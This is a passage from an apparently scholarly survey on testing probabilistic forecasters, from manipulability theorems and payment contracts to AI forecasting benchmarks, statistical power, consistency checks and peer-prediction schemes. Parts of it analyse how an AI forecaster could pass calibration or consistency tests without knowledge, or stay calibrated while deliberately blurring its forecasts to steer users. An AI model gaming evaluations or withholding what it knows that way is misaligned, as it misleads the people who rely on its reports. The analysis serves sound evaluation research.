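The general test uses a theorem of Henri Lebesgue to divide the possible sequences into two groups. Bob's theory gives the first group probability zero, so Alice rejects him if the data fall there. Within the second group, anything with probability zero under his theory also has probability zero under hers. His forecasts then end up agreeing with hers, so in the long run she loses nothing by following them. The test needs no assumption about what an ignorant Bob believes, but it measures harm by Alice's default theory, which may be wrong, and it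 requires an infinite record to produce a result.

### Paying Bob from what he earns

In Olszewski and Peski's model, Alice has a default action for each day but no theory of her own. She measures the value of Bob's forecasts by how much more she earns when she acts on them. If he is an expert, she wants to earn almost as much as she would if he told her the truth and she paid only for his time on the days when his forecasts were worth it. If he is ignorant, she wants to earn almost as much as she would without him.

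Their solution for a very patient Alice works like a job with a probation period. Bob chooses a number of grace days during which she can't dismiss him. After that, she dismisses him for good as soon as her average gain over the default, minus his pay, falls below zero. Until then, she pays him enough to cover his time, plus a small share of what she gains.

The grace days protect a true expert from dismissal after an unlucky start, and he can choose how many to have based on the law he knows. They also let an ignorant Bob lose Alice some money. Suppose his advice and pay can cost her at most 5 a day, and he chooses 100 grace days. He can cost her about 500 before she dismisses him, which averages only 0.005 a day over 100,000 days. If Bob is instead an expert whose forecasts earn her 3 a day and whose time costs 1, she keeps nearly 2 a day for as long as he stays.

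Alice's loss is guaranteed to be small for every sequence of outcomes and every set of forecasts, so Olszewski and Peski don't have to specify Bob's attitude to uncertainty, such as whether he fears the worst or has a prior. An ignorant Bob may well sign the contract, and Alice may never find out how much he knows. Olszewski and Peski compare this guarantee with James Hannan's 1957 theorem that someone who receives advice from several sources can do as well on average, in the long run, as by following the best source alone.

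This is compatible with the 2007 impossibility result because Alice has given up two of the demands behind it. She no longer needs to know Bob's type, and she no longer has to make the contract profitable for an expert whose forecasts wouldn't change her action.

The contract works only if Alice is patient, because the grace days come first. If she discounts the future by 1% a day, the first 100 days carry 63% of the total weight. At 0.01% a day, they carry about 1%. Olszewski and Peski show that for any fixed discount rate, no menu of contracts meets both of her aims. As the rate approaches zero, suitable menus exist if she can rehire a forecaster after a break, but not if a break is always final, for instance because forecasting requires equipment or knowledge of her business that Bob loses when he leaves. Alice must also promise at the start to act on his forecasts, even if his choice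 of contract makes her suspicious.

### Bob's fear of a better rival

Barreras and Riascos return to the aim of keeping ignorant forecasters out, and they need only one day of data. Their contract makes Bob's payment depend on a second forecaster, Carol. Alice pays him a small bonus b plus the amount by which his Brier score is better than Carol's, and he pays the difference if the total is negative. If Bob knows that the chance of rain is p and Carol says c, he expects

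(p − c)² + b.

This is positive whatever Carol says, so a true expert signs, and because the score is proper, he reports honestly.

Suppose an ignorant Bob thinks the chance of rain may be 20% or 80%, and that Carol may know which. His safest forecast is 50%. If Carol knows the true chance, his expected payment is b − 0.3² = b − 0.09, so with a bonus b of 0.05 he expects to lose 0.04. Choosing a forecast at random can't improve his worst case, so he refuses the contract. Alice no longer has to know that one of the two forecasters is informed, as she did when she compared likelihoods, because Bob will refuse if he fears that Carol might be.

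The argument works if the bonus is less than a quarter of the squared distance between two forecasts that Bob considers plausible. Barreras and Riascos set it at half the squared distance, which is 0.18 in this case. That is too high, because Bob could say 50% and be sure of an expected gain of at least 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09, so he would sign. To set the bonus, Alice has to know something about what Bob considers possible, and Barreras and Riascos suggest that she ask him for two plausible forecasts before she writes the contract. But if he knows what she will do with them, he has a reason to name two that are far apart, since that raises his bonus.

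The same contract can separate two forecasters who are both only partly informed. For example, Carol might know the chance of rain to within 10 percentage points and Bob to within 30. With a bonus of 0.05, Carol's worst-case payoff is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 and Bob's is 0.05 − 0.09 = −0.04, so only Carol signs.

Two ignorant forecasters can defeat the contract by agreeing on a number. If both say 50%, their scores are equal and each collects the bonus. The contract also deters Bob only if he gives full weight to the possibility that Carol knows the truth. If he is confident that she is also ignorant and will say 50%, he can say 50% too and expect to gain 0.05.

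### Experts who can find out more

In all these contracts, a true expert already knows the law when he signs. An expert can also be someone who is able to find out the law, as in Whitmeyer and Zhang's work on falsifiability. Suppose the urn in the earlier example lacks one of ten colours. Alice pays Bob 1 to name the missing colour and fines him 20 if the next ball drawn has the colour he named. If he can examine the urn at a cost of 0.2, he names the missing colour and gains 0.8. If he can't, he does best in the worst case by naming a colour at random. Whichever colour is drawn, there is a 10% chance that he named it, so his expected payoff is 1 − 2 = −1 and he refuses.

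The possible urns form a set with gaps, like the probabilities of rain that Alice could use for her bet. An average of two urns that lack different colours lacks none, so it isn't one of the possible urns. The chance to learn also lets Alice separate a competent Bob from an incompetent one by what they can discover after her offer, even if both know equally little when she makes it. But a Bob who can't examine the urn and is 90% sure that red is missing would also sign, so her contract again relies on his caution or on his having no strong hunch.

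### Choosing the better of two kinds of forecaster

Real forecasters are rarely perfectly informed or completely ignorant. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, consider a politician who watches a forecaster during one election campaign and then decides whether to hire him for the next. She can't pay or fine him. He is equally likely to be good or bad. Both kinds receive a stream of private signals about which side will win, but the good forecaster's signals are right more often. Unlike the pessimistic Bob, both start from the same known prior, which gives each side an equal chance of winning.

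If Alice could see the signals, she would check how well they agreed with each other and with the result, because better signals agree more often. But a forecaster who reports his own signals can always make them look consistent. Deb and colleagues prove that if Alice has to follow a fixed rule without lotteries, she can do no better than ask for a single prediction at a well-chosen time and hire the forecaster if it comes true. His best choice is then to name the side he thinks is more likely to win.

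The timing matters because a bad forecaster eventually becomes almost as accurate as a good one. This happens, for example, if each signal is right with probability 80% for a good forecaster and 60% for a bad one, and each forecaster predicts the side that most of his signals favour.

| Signals before the prediction | Good forecaster is right | Bad forecaster is right | Difference in percentage points |
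|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.8% | 24.8 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 68.3% | 26.0 |
| 7 | 96.7% | 71.0% | 25.6 |
| 21 | 99.9% | 82.6% | 17.3 |

Alice should ask for his prediction after five signals and ignore anything he says later. Someone who received no signals would be right half the time. Deb and colleagues show that the single-prediction rule remains the best fixed rule for many other kinds of signals and forecasters, as long as the event has only two possible outcomes. Alice doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance. If the campaign is long enough, she can do better by hiring him with a probability that depends on the order of his reports.

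The impossibility theorems don't apply to the rule because it guarantees much less. It may reject some good forecasters, and it doesn't deter bad ones, who all want the job. In the example, a correct prediction after five signals raises the probability that the forecaster is good from 50% to 58%.

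## What the track records of AI forecasters show

An AI forecaster today is usually a large language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, inside a program that makes it search for news, work through a question and give a probability. Developers often run several models on the same question and combine their answers. Testers ask these systems about real events, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March 2026. In a live test, the AI makes its forecast before anyone knows the answer. A backtest uses questions whose answers are already known, which the tester tries to keep from the AI.

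### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a live benchmark called FutureEval. It ranks AI models that all get the same prompt, includes tournaments for outside developers' bots, and compares both with people (Metaculus, 2026). In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten of the platform's best human forecasters, called Pros, answered 99 of them.

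Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It chose the ten bots for the bot team by their results on questions the Pros didn't answer, so a bot couldn't join the team through luck on the 99 questions that both groups answered. It combined each team's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions. On those questions, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pro team's. This is the likelihood comparison that Al-Najjar and Weinstein studied, averaged over the questions.

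The table takes the earlier seasons from *AI forecasting in 2026*, the spring result from Metaculus, and the summer result from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. A negative score means the Pros did better. The last interval is an estimate from Wilson's p-value of 0.935.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
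| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The bots have clearly improved since 2025, but these results don't show that they have caught up. The summer interval still includes leads of up to six points for either side. If the Pros' true lead is 1.25 points and scores vary as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need about 830 shared questions to confirm that lead, which would take more than eight seasons like spring's.

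Individual Pros still do well. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup, in which people and bots compete on new questions each week. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth, with people third and fourth. A year earlier, Metaculus's own entry, a bot with a simple prompt and a news search, finished 37th out of about 550.

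Luck can affect the rankings in a tournament like this. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the winning bot averaged 18.9 points a question over 288 questions, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.7 points. The tenth-place bot averaged only 5 points less. With a quarter as many questions, the winner's interval would be about twice as wide. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

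Some developers point to their profits instead. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million, about 55,000 times as much, in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. By Vovk and Shafer's betting argument, if Kalshi's prices had been the right probabilities and he had added no money, his chance of doing this would have been at most 1 in 55,000. His profit would be strong evidence against the prices if Alice had chosen him before he started. But newspapers write about winners, and if a million people had traded on the site, luck alone could have produced up to 18 such fortunes on average.

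### ForecastBench and the market price

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live benchmark. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Software generates the other half from databases, such as those of share prices or armed conflicts. The human baseline is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above them on market questions. The p-value for its overall score was 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the one observed would be common if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This doesn't show that they are, because a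 small sample can be too small to detect a real difference.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems have kept improving while the human baseline has not been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in how they compare with AI. But the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

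The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data and code, reports that 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had an answer. To adjust for the different questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their questions and the market 0.1003, a lead of 0.0173. Cassi's lead on its own questions was 0.0220, which is 0.0047 larger, but the reported intervals for the two leads imply an uncertainty of about 0.024 either way in that difference.

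ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a forecaster who knows nothing else can repeat it. Dominus calculated the score this would get on the benchmark's scale, where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
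| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 score no better than someone who repeats the price. Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against the fresher price on the day they were due. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters do beat the price if each is tested alone. Testing them alone is reasonable because other people had already singled them out.

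The published scores also change even when the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the scale depends on the whole pool of questions, and the later questions were harder for the market.

### Backtests and leaked answers

A live test takes months, while a backtest can give a result in a day. Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that information from after the forecast date can leak into a backtest in many ways, and that good results may not carry over to real forecasting.

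The simplest leak is through training. A model trained on text that reports an election result can't forecast that election, and telling it to ignore the result doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that measured a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to answer as if they lacked information from their training.

Search can leak answers too. A tester may allow only pages dated before the event, but a website can update a page later and keep the original date. A page about a candidate might then mention her victory or link to a newer story about it.

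The way questions are selected can reveal their answers even if the AI sees no later text. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects questions like "Will this happen by 2030?" and keeps only those that already have an answer. Nearly all the answers will be yes, because a question like this usually can't be answered no until 2030. A forecaster who has noticed this can say 99% every time and appear highly skilled.

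One well-known claim of superhuman forecasting, by Long Phan and co-authors in 2024, came from a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions. The AI had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the result didn't replicate on other questions and that faulty dates in Google's index may have leaked information. The AI was also ahead only after its developers recalibrated its forecasts but not the crowd's. Without recalibration, it scored 0.0999.

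### Bench to the Future 2

Testers can keep search from leaking the answers by saving web pages before the events happen. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues) introduces Bench to the Future 2, a set of 1,417 questions from October 2025 whose answers were known by the end of that year. The AI can search only a frozen collection of 15 million documents, about 10,000 for each question. The table shows the results for four AI agents given the same simple prompt. The last column is refinement, described in the earlier section, which is the Brier score minus its calibration part.

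| Agent | Brier score | Gap to the best agent (95% interval) | Calibration | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | | 0.005 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 (0.002 to 0.021) | 0.012 | 0.131 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.020 (0.012 to 0.029) | 0.010 | 0.141 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta (1,300 questions) | 0.165 | 0.033 (0.022 to 0.044) | 0.003 | 0.162 |

Liptay and colleagues also built their own forecaster, which scored 0.119 on 1,367 of the questions, compared with 0.130 for Opus 4.6. They had no human forecasts to compare with, so the benchmark ranks AI systems only against each other.

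A frozen benchmark goes out of date quickly. Liptay and colleagues couldn't test Claude Opus 4.7, which had training data up to January 2026, because they found that answers had leaked into its forecasts. Agents also can't look up anything that the benchmark's creators failed to save. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) criticises fixed collections for this and offers 287 questions with an archive that agents can use to research them. *FutureSim* (2026) instead replays 88 days of news, releasing articles to the agent as the simulated date advances.

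### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose Alice compares two forecasters on the same n questions. For each question she subtracts one Brier score from the other, which removes much of the effect of how hard the question was. If these differences have a standard deviation of σ and the questions are independent, an average gap of d is significant at the 5% level when

n ≥ (1.96 × σ / d)².

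For σ = 0.15 and d = 0.01, this gives 29.4², or about 860 questions. If the true gap is 0.01, Alice has only about an even chance of a significant result with 860 questions, because the observed gap will be smaller than the true one half the time. She needs about 1,770 questions for an 80% chance.

A gap of 0.01 isn't trivial. Liptay and colleagues equate it with a 10-point advantage on every question, or a 50-point advantage on one question in 25. But a single question can easily outweigh it. When they asked whether Nigerian university staff would declare a new strike of at least a week, Opus 4.6 gave a probability of 72% and their own forecaster gave 30%. There was no such strike, so the scores differed by 0.43. In a test of fifty questions, that question alone would have changed the average gap by almost 0.009.

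The value of 0.15 is realistic. The intervals in Bench to the Future 2 imply that the difference between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro has a standard deviation of about 0.18, and the difference between two versions of Gemini about 0.13. Liptay and colleagues claim in their abstract that the benchmark can detect a difference of 0.004. With a standard deviation of 0.15, that would take about 5,400 questions. The benchmark has 1,417, so the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.077, which happens only when two forecasters make very similar forecasts. Their own check of statistical power used a gap of 0.009, and the smallest gap they report as significant is 0.007. By the same calculation, Phan's gap of 0.0018 would need about 27,000 questions instead of 177.

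Correlated questions push these numbers up. If a ceasefire collapses unexpectedly, a forecaster who trusted it may do badly on ten questions at once. For groups of m questions, where the score differences within a group have correlation ρ, Alice has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so a test that would need 860 independent questions needs about 2,400. The questions in Bench to the Future 2 all cover the same three months, and several concern the same subject, such as diplomacy over the Gaza war. If a factor of 2.8 applied there, the 1,417 questions would be worth about 500 independent ones, and Opus 4.6's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro would no longer be statistically significant.

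Testing claims about very rare events takes far more data. Suppose Bob gives each of many unlikely events a chance of 0.1%, Carol says 0.2%, and Carol is right. Carol's expected advantage is (0.002 − 0.001)², or one millionth of a point per question. Scores also vary little on such questions, but Alice would still need about 31,000 independent ones to confirm the advantage. If all 1,417 questions in a benchmark were of this kind, Alice would expect 1.4 of the events to happen if Bob were right and 2.8 if Carol were. To conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is at most 0.1%, Alice would need about 3,000 questions with none of the events happening.

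### Comparisons and calibration curves

The Metaculus scores, the Cup places, the ForecastBench rankings and the Brier gaps in Bench to the Future 2 all compare forecasters with one another. The manipulability theorems about a lone forecaster don't invalidate these comparisons, because an ignorant forecaster can't guarantee that he will match an informed rival.

The theorems do undercut calibration curves, which plot forecasts against observed frequencies. Liptay and colleagues publish these curves for their own forecaster and three of the agents. Their forecaster's curve follows the diagonal closely, but that alone would not be evidence of knowledge. Grok 4.20 was the best calibrated of the four agents but had the worst Brier score. Always forecasting the overall share of yes answers would have given better calibration than Grok's and a Brier score of about 0.20.

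Bob can't use the two-neighbour rule in a test that asks all its questions before revealing any answers, but he can correct his forecasts with the answers from earlier rounds. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this kind of recalibration improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, which is more than the gap between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Recalibration requires no new knowledge of the events.

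Comparisons are also limited, because what they show depends on the rival. On ForecastBench, a forecaster can beat most of the field by copying the market. The Pros and superforecasters are not true experts in the sense of the theorems, so matching them shows only that a bot forecasts about as well as very good human forecasters on similar questions. Its skill may not extend to other kinds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

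## Judging AI forecasts that people cannot check

A benchmark can score a forecast only after the outcome is known. People also want forecasts about 2050, about catastrophes that may never happen, and about what a policy would do if adopted. Alice has few or no outcomes to check these forecasts against. If Bob is an AI system, he also differs from the forecaster in the theorems.

### How far the theorems describe an AI system

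In the proofs, Bob knows the test and wants to pass it. Training can have a similar effect on a model, even though the model may have no description of the test and no goal of passing it. Developers score the model's answers and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely, so after enough rounds it fits the score. This is an inference, since the theorems aren't about training. Training also offers weaker protection than Bob's lottery, which works on every sequence of outcomes, because it only favours the kind of answer that did well on past questions. A model trained on Brier scores for real events can often improve only by learning about the world, but one trained on calibration alone could learn to repeat base rates.

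Bob's lottery also requires random choices, which language models can make. Alice could start 100 fresh copies of the model and ask them all the same question. If Bob draws a theory at random each time, the copies will give different answers, and she will see that he is using a lottery. But he can avoid this by using one fixed seed for his random choices, so that every copy gives the same answers. The lottery still protects him as long as the outcomes don't depend on the seed.

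Fresh copies of a model make it more practical to test a whole theory. Alice can tell one copy that the last 40 days were dry and another that they were wet, and neither copy sees what she told the other. She can still only sample the possible histories, because there are far too many to ask about them all. The answers also may not belong to a single theory. In the theorems, a theory gives one probability after each history, however Alice words the question, but a model's forecasts can change with the wording. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked models about future share returns and found that one model's forecasts for the next day were more consistent with each other when the prompt told it to consider the next three days instead of two.

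An AI system may have far more computing power than Alice, which rules out tests that require her to simulate it by a deadline. She could compare it with a rival model instead, but that works only if the rival knows something different. Two models trained on much the same text may share mistakes. If both put the chance of some event 20 points too high, comparing them won't reveal the error. Two ignorant forecasters can also pass cross-calibration by colluding to make identical forecasts, and similar models might make identical forecasts without colluding. The theorems don't cover how often that would happen, so it would have to be measured.

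### Checking forecasts against each other

Even without knowing the outcomes, Alice can check whether Bob's forecasts are consistent with each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for systems whose answers people can't judge one by one. For example, if an event has a 70% chance, its opposite must have a 30% chance. If Bob breaks a rule like this, at least one of his forecasts is wrong, although Alice can't tell which. GPT-4, then a leading model, broke this rule by more than 20 percentage points on 11% of question pairs. On a harder check based on Bayes' rule, which measures violations on its own scale, 59% of GPT-4's answers exceeded the same threshold.

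Andrews and Sarkar measure such errors by the money someone could make from them. In one of their examples, a model gave a 40% chance that a share's next daily return would fall in a band just below zero, and a 38.33% chance that it would fall in an equally wide band just above zero. It gave 81.67% for the two bands together, although the separate chances add up to 78.33%. Suppose Alice can buy or sell tickets priced at these probabilities, each paying 1 if the return falls in the named band.

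| Alice's bet | Cash now | Return in lower band | Return in upper band | Return in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the lower band | −0.4000 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the upper band | −0.3833 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Sell both bands together | +0.8167 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | +0.0334 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She keeps 0.0334 whatever happens, or 0.0111 per ticket. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a *Dutch book*. Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite list of forecasts allows no Dutch book exactly when some probability law agrees with all of them. The largest guaranteed profit per ticket equals the smallest change to the forecasts that would make them consistent. Here, raising the first two forecasts and lowering the third, each by 1.11 points, makes them add up.

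Consistency and accuracy tend to go together. Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models by this profit and by Brier score, and the rank correlation was 0.91. The profit varied much more, from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. (Some of the models may have seen the returns in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.)

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found that the link between consistency and accuracy depends heavily on which check is used. The table shows the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score for four of their ten checks and for all ten together. A positive number means more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

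| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is within its logical limits | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues point out that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. They also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, so people could compare forecasters years before the answers were known.

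Alice can't use correlations between models to decide which of a single model's answers to trust. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) studies this problem using made-up cases with known probabilities. A model might read a news source's track record and then estimate, in separate conversations, how likely the source is to be careful, how likely its claim is to be true if it is careful and if it isn't, and how likely the claim is to be true overall. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance that the source is careful, a 90% chance that the claim is true if so, and a 50% chance if not. The overall chance should then be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 62%. If the model gives 75% when asked directly, at least one of its four estimates is wrong.

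In all seven models Potash tested, larger gaps of this kind went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this is automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The two best models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged gaps of less than two percentage points. Rewording the questions showed that some gaps were mostly noise, which Alice could reduce by averaging several answers. Others appeared in every wording, so asking again wouldn't remove them.

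### Why a consistent forecaster may know nothing

Bob can pass every consistency check without knowing anything about the weather. He can pick any probability law and calculate all his answers from it, which takes only logic and arithmetic. For example, he could treat each day's weather as the toss of a fair coin or, as Andrews and Sarkar note, be certain of one absurd outcome.

No set of checks can solve this problem if Alice never uses outcomes. She wants to accept a true expert whichever law is true, so she must accept every law that an expert might report. Her verdict doesn't depend on what happens, so she must also accept each of those laws when it is false. Bob can therefore pass by reporting any one of them, without the lottery he used against tests with outcomes.

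Even cruder forecasters can pass simple checks. Paleka and colleagues mention that someone who answers 50% to every question passes three of their checks, but by their definitions that person passes seven of the ten. The three failures include both checks on conditional probabilities, which were among the best guides to accuracy. For example, if A has a 50% chance and B has a 50% chance given A, the chance of both is 25%, but this forecaster would answer 50%.

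Forcing forecasts to be consistent doesn't reliably make them accurate either. Suppose Bob gives rain a 90% chance and dry weather a 30% chance. The nearest consistent pair is 80% and 20%. If the true chance of rain is 90%, this correction improves his forecast of dry weather but worsens his forecast of rain. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports that a correction of this kind raised a model's accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on statements paired with their negations, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that said the same thing in different words.

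A model can sometimes make its forecasts more consistent and more accurate by reconsidering its reasons. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read a forecaster's reasoning on related questions and revise the probabilities together. They then tested it on later questions from ForecastBench.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of ordering rules |
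|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model told to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |

Under an ordering rule, for instance, a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% than by at least 1%. Two methods removed every ordering violation, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the gain came from the evidence in the reasoning rather than from the consistency rules alone.

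Alice would also be wrong to treat every inconsistent forecaster as ignorant. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. Its estimate of the winning chances sometimes changed by up to 69% when they turned or mirrored the board in positions where that makes no difference. Such large failures were rare, and a targeted search found up to nine times more of them than random sampling. A few random checks could therefore miss serious errors in a very capable system.

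### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Alice could use other people's forecasts in place of the missing outcome. Under *reciprocal scoring*, forecasters earn more the closer they come to what others forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions whose outcomes could be checked. People randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for long-range risks, where objective scores are hard to get.

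When forecasters are paid for agreeing with each other, their incentive to be accurate depends on what each expects the others to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on. Suppose Alice pays Bob 1 − (b − c)², where b is his forecast and c is Carol's, and pays Carol by the same formula. If Bob and Carol have the same evidence and both report what it implies, neither can gain by changing their answer. But if both always say 50%, or any other fixed number, they also collect the full payment and have no reason to change. Game theorists call these fixed-answer cases *uninformative equilibria*.

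Reciprocal scoring can also give forecasters a lower score for reporting what only they know. Suppose Bob has private evidence that puts the chance of a war at 90%, and he expects Carol to say 40%. He expects to score 0.75 if he reports 90% and 1 if he reports 40%. If Bob is an AI that knows more than the people Alice compares him with, this score rewards him for predicting their opinion instead of reporting his own. The experiment with human forecasters doesn't settle whether that would happen with AI systems.

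Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to use private evidence by comparing each forecaster with someone better informed. Forecasters report one after another. After each report the market closes with some probability, and all but a few forecasters are paid according to the final forecast. If Bob says p and the final forecast is r, the payment rule gives him

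r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p),

which is the logarithmic score with r in place of the outcome. His expected payment is highest when p equals the value he expects r to have.

Suppose Bob's evidence puts the chance of an event at 60%. He thinks later evidence is equally likely to move an honest final forecaster to 80% or to 40%. The average is 60%, so he should say 60%. This works because an honest forecaster who has all of Bob's evidence and more will, on average, give the same probability Bob's evidence supports now. If Bob instead expects the final forecaster to say 50% whatever the evidence, he does best by saying 50% too.

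*Peer prediction* means paying people based on how their reports compare with other people's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classes self-resolving markets as a version of it in which people report in turn. The paper expresses doubt about ordinary markets that pay out on their own final price, because nothing outside the market anchors that price. Researchers once used the final price to settle a market on the replication of scientific studies, after the replications had taken too long. But the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so the case is weak evidence of how people behave when they know there won't be any.

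Choosing a forecaster to compare Bob with is harder when the forecasters are AIs. A second copy of Bob has no extra evidence, and a similar model may repeat his mistakes and so seem to confirm them. Alice may also have nobody better informed than Bob to compare him with. These limits come from how the payments work, and they would apply even if all the systems were honest.

### What a calibrated forecaster can leave out

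Bob may know the true probabilities and still not share them. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) study a forecaster who cares how people act on the forecasts and must stay calibrated to keep their trust. They prove that the forecaster can produce any *mean-preserving contraction* of the truthful forecasts, which means grouping days with different true probabilities and announcing each group's average. The result holds for processes whose long-run behaviour is stable, such as the Markov weather in the earlier examples.

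Their main example is a financial platform. On half of all days the market has a 95% chance of being in a good state, and on the other half it has a 5% chance. The platform gains reputation from confident forecasts, but users spend more time on it when the forecasts leave them unsure. With a suitable balance between these aims, its best policy is to announce only a chance of 85% or 15%. Here is how it could do so over 1,800 days.

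| True chance of a good state | Days | Announced as 85% | Announced as 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 900 | 800 | 100 |
| 5% | 900 | 100 | 800 |
| Expected days in a good state | 900 | 765 of 900 (85%) | 135 of 900 (15%) |

The announced forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Yet on one in nine of the days when a good state is almost certain, the platform's forecast is that it is unlikely. The platform can't announce 100% and 0% instead, because an average is never more extreme than the numbers that went into it.

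The loss shows up in the Brier score, which averages 0.1275 for these forecasts and would average 0.0475 for truthful ones. But Alice can recognise 0.1275 as poor only if she knows that someone could do better. If the platform is an AI system that understands the market better than any rival, she may mistake its vagueness for real uncertainty. Jain and Perchet don't discuss AI systems, but their result would apply to one trained to keep people using it. Training could favour vaguer answers without the system planning to deceive anyone.

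An ignorant forecaster can stay calibrated too, but can't exploit the test as well. Jain and Perchet show that if the market follows a Markov chain the forecaster doesn't know, the forecaster can still guarantee roughly the payoff from always announcing the long-run average. A forecaster who knows the chain can choose which days to mix. A self-interested forecaster who knows more can therefore better influence what people do while still passing the calibration test.

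### Advice about options nobody tries

When someone acts on advice, they see the result of the option they chose but not of the one they rejected. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether the public can still tell which is better informed, a decision-maker or an adviser. His examples are a government and an opposition, but a person who takes advice from an AI system is in the same position.

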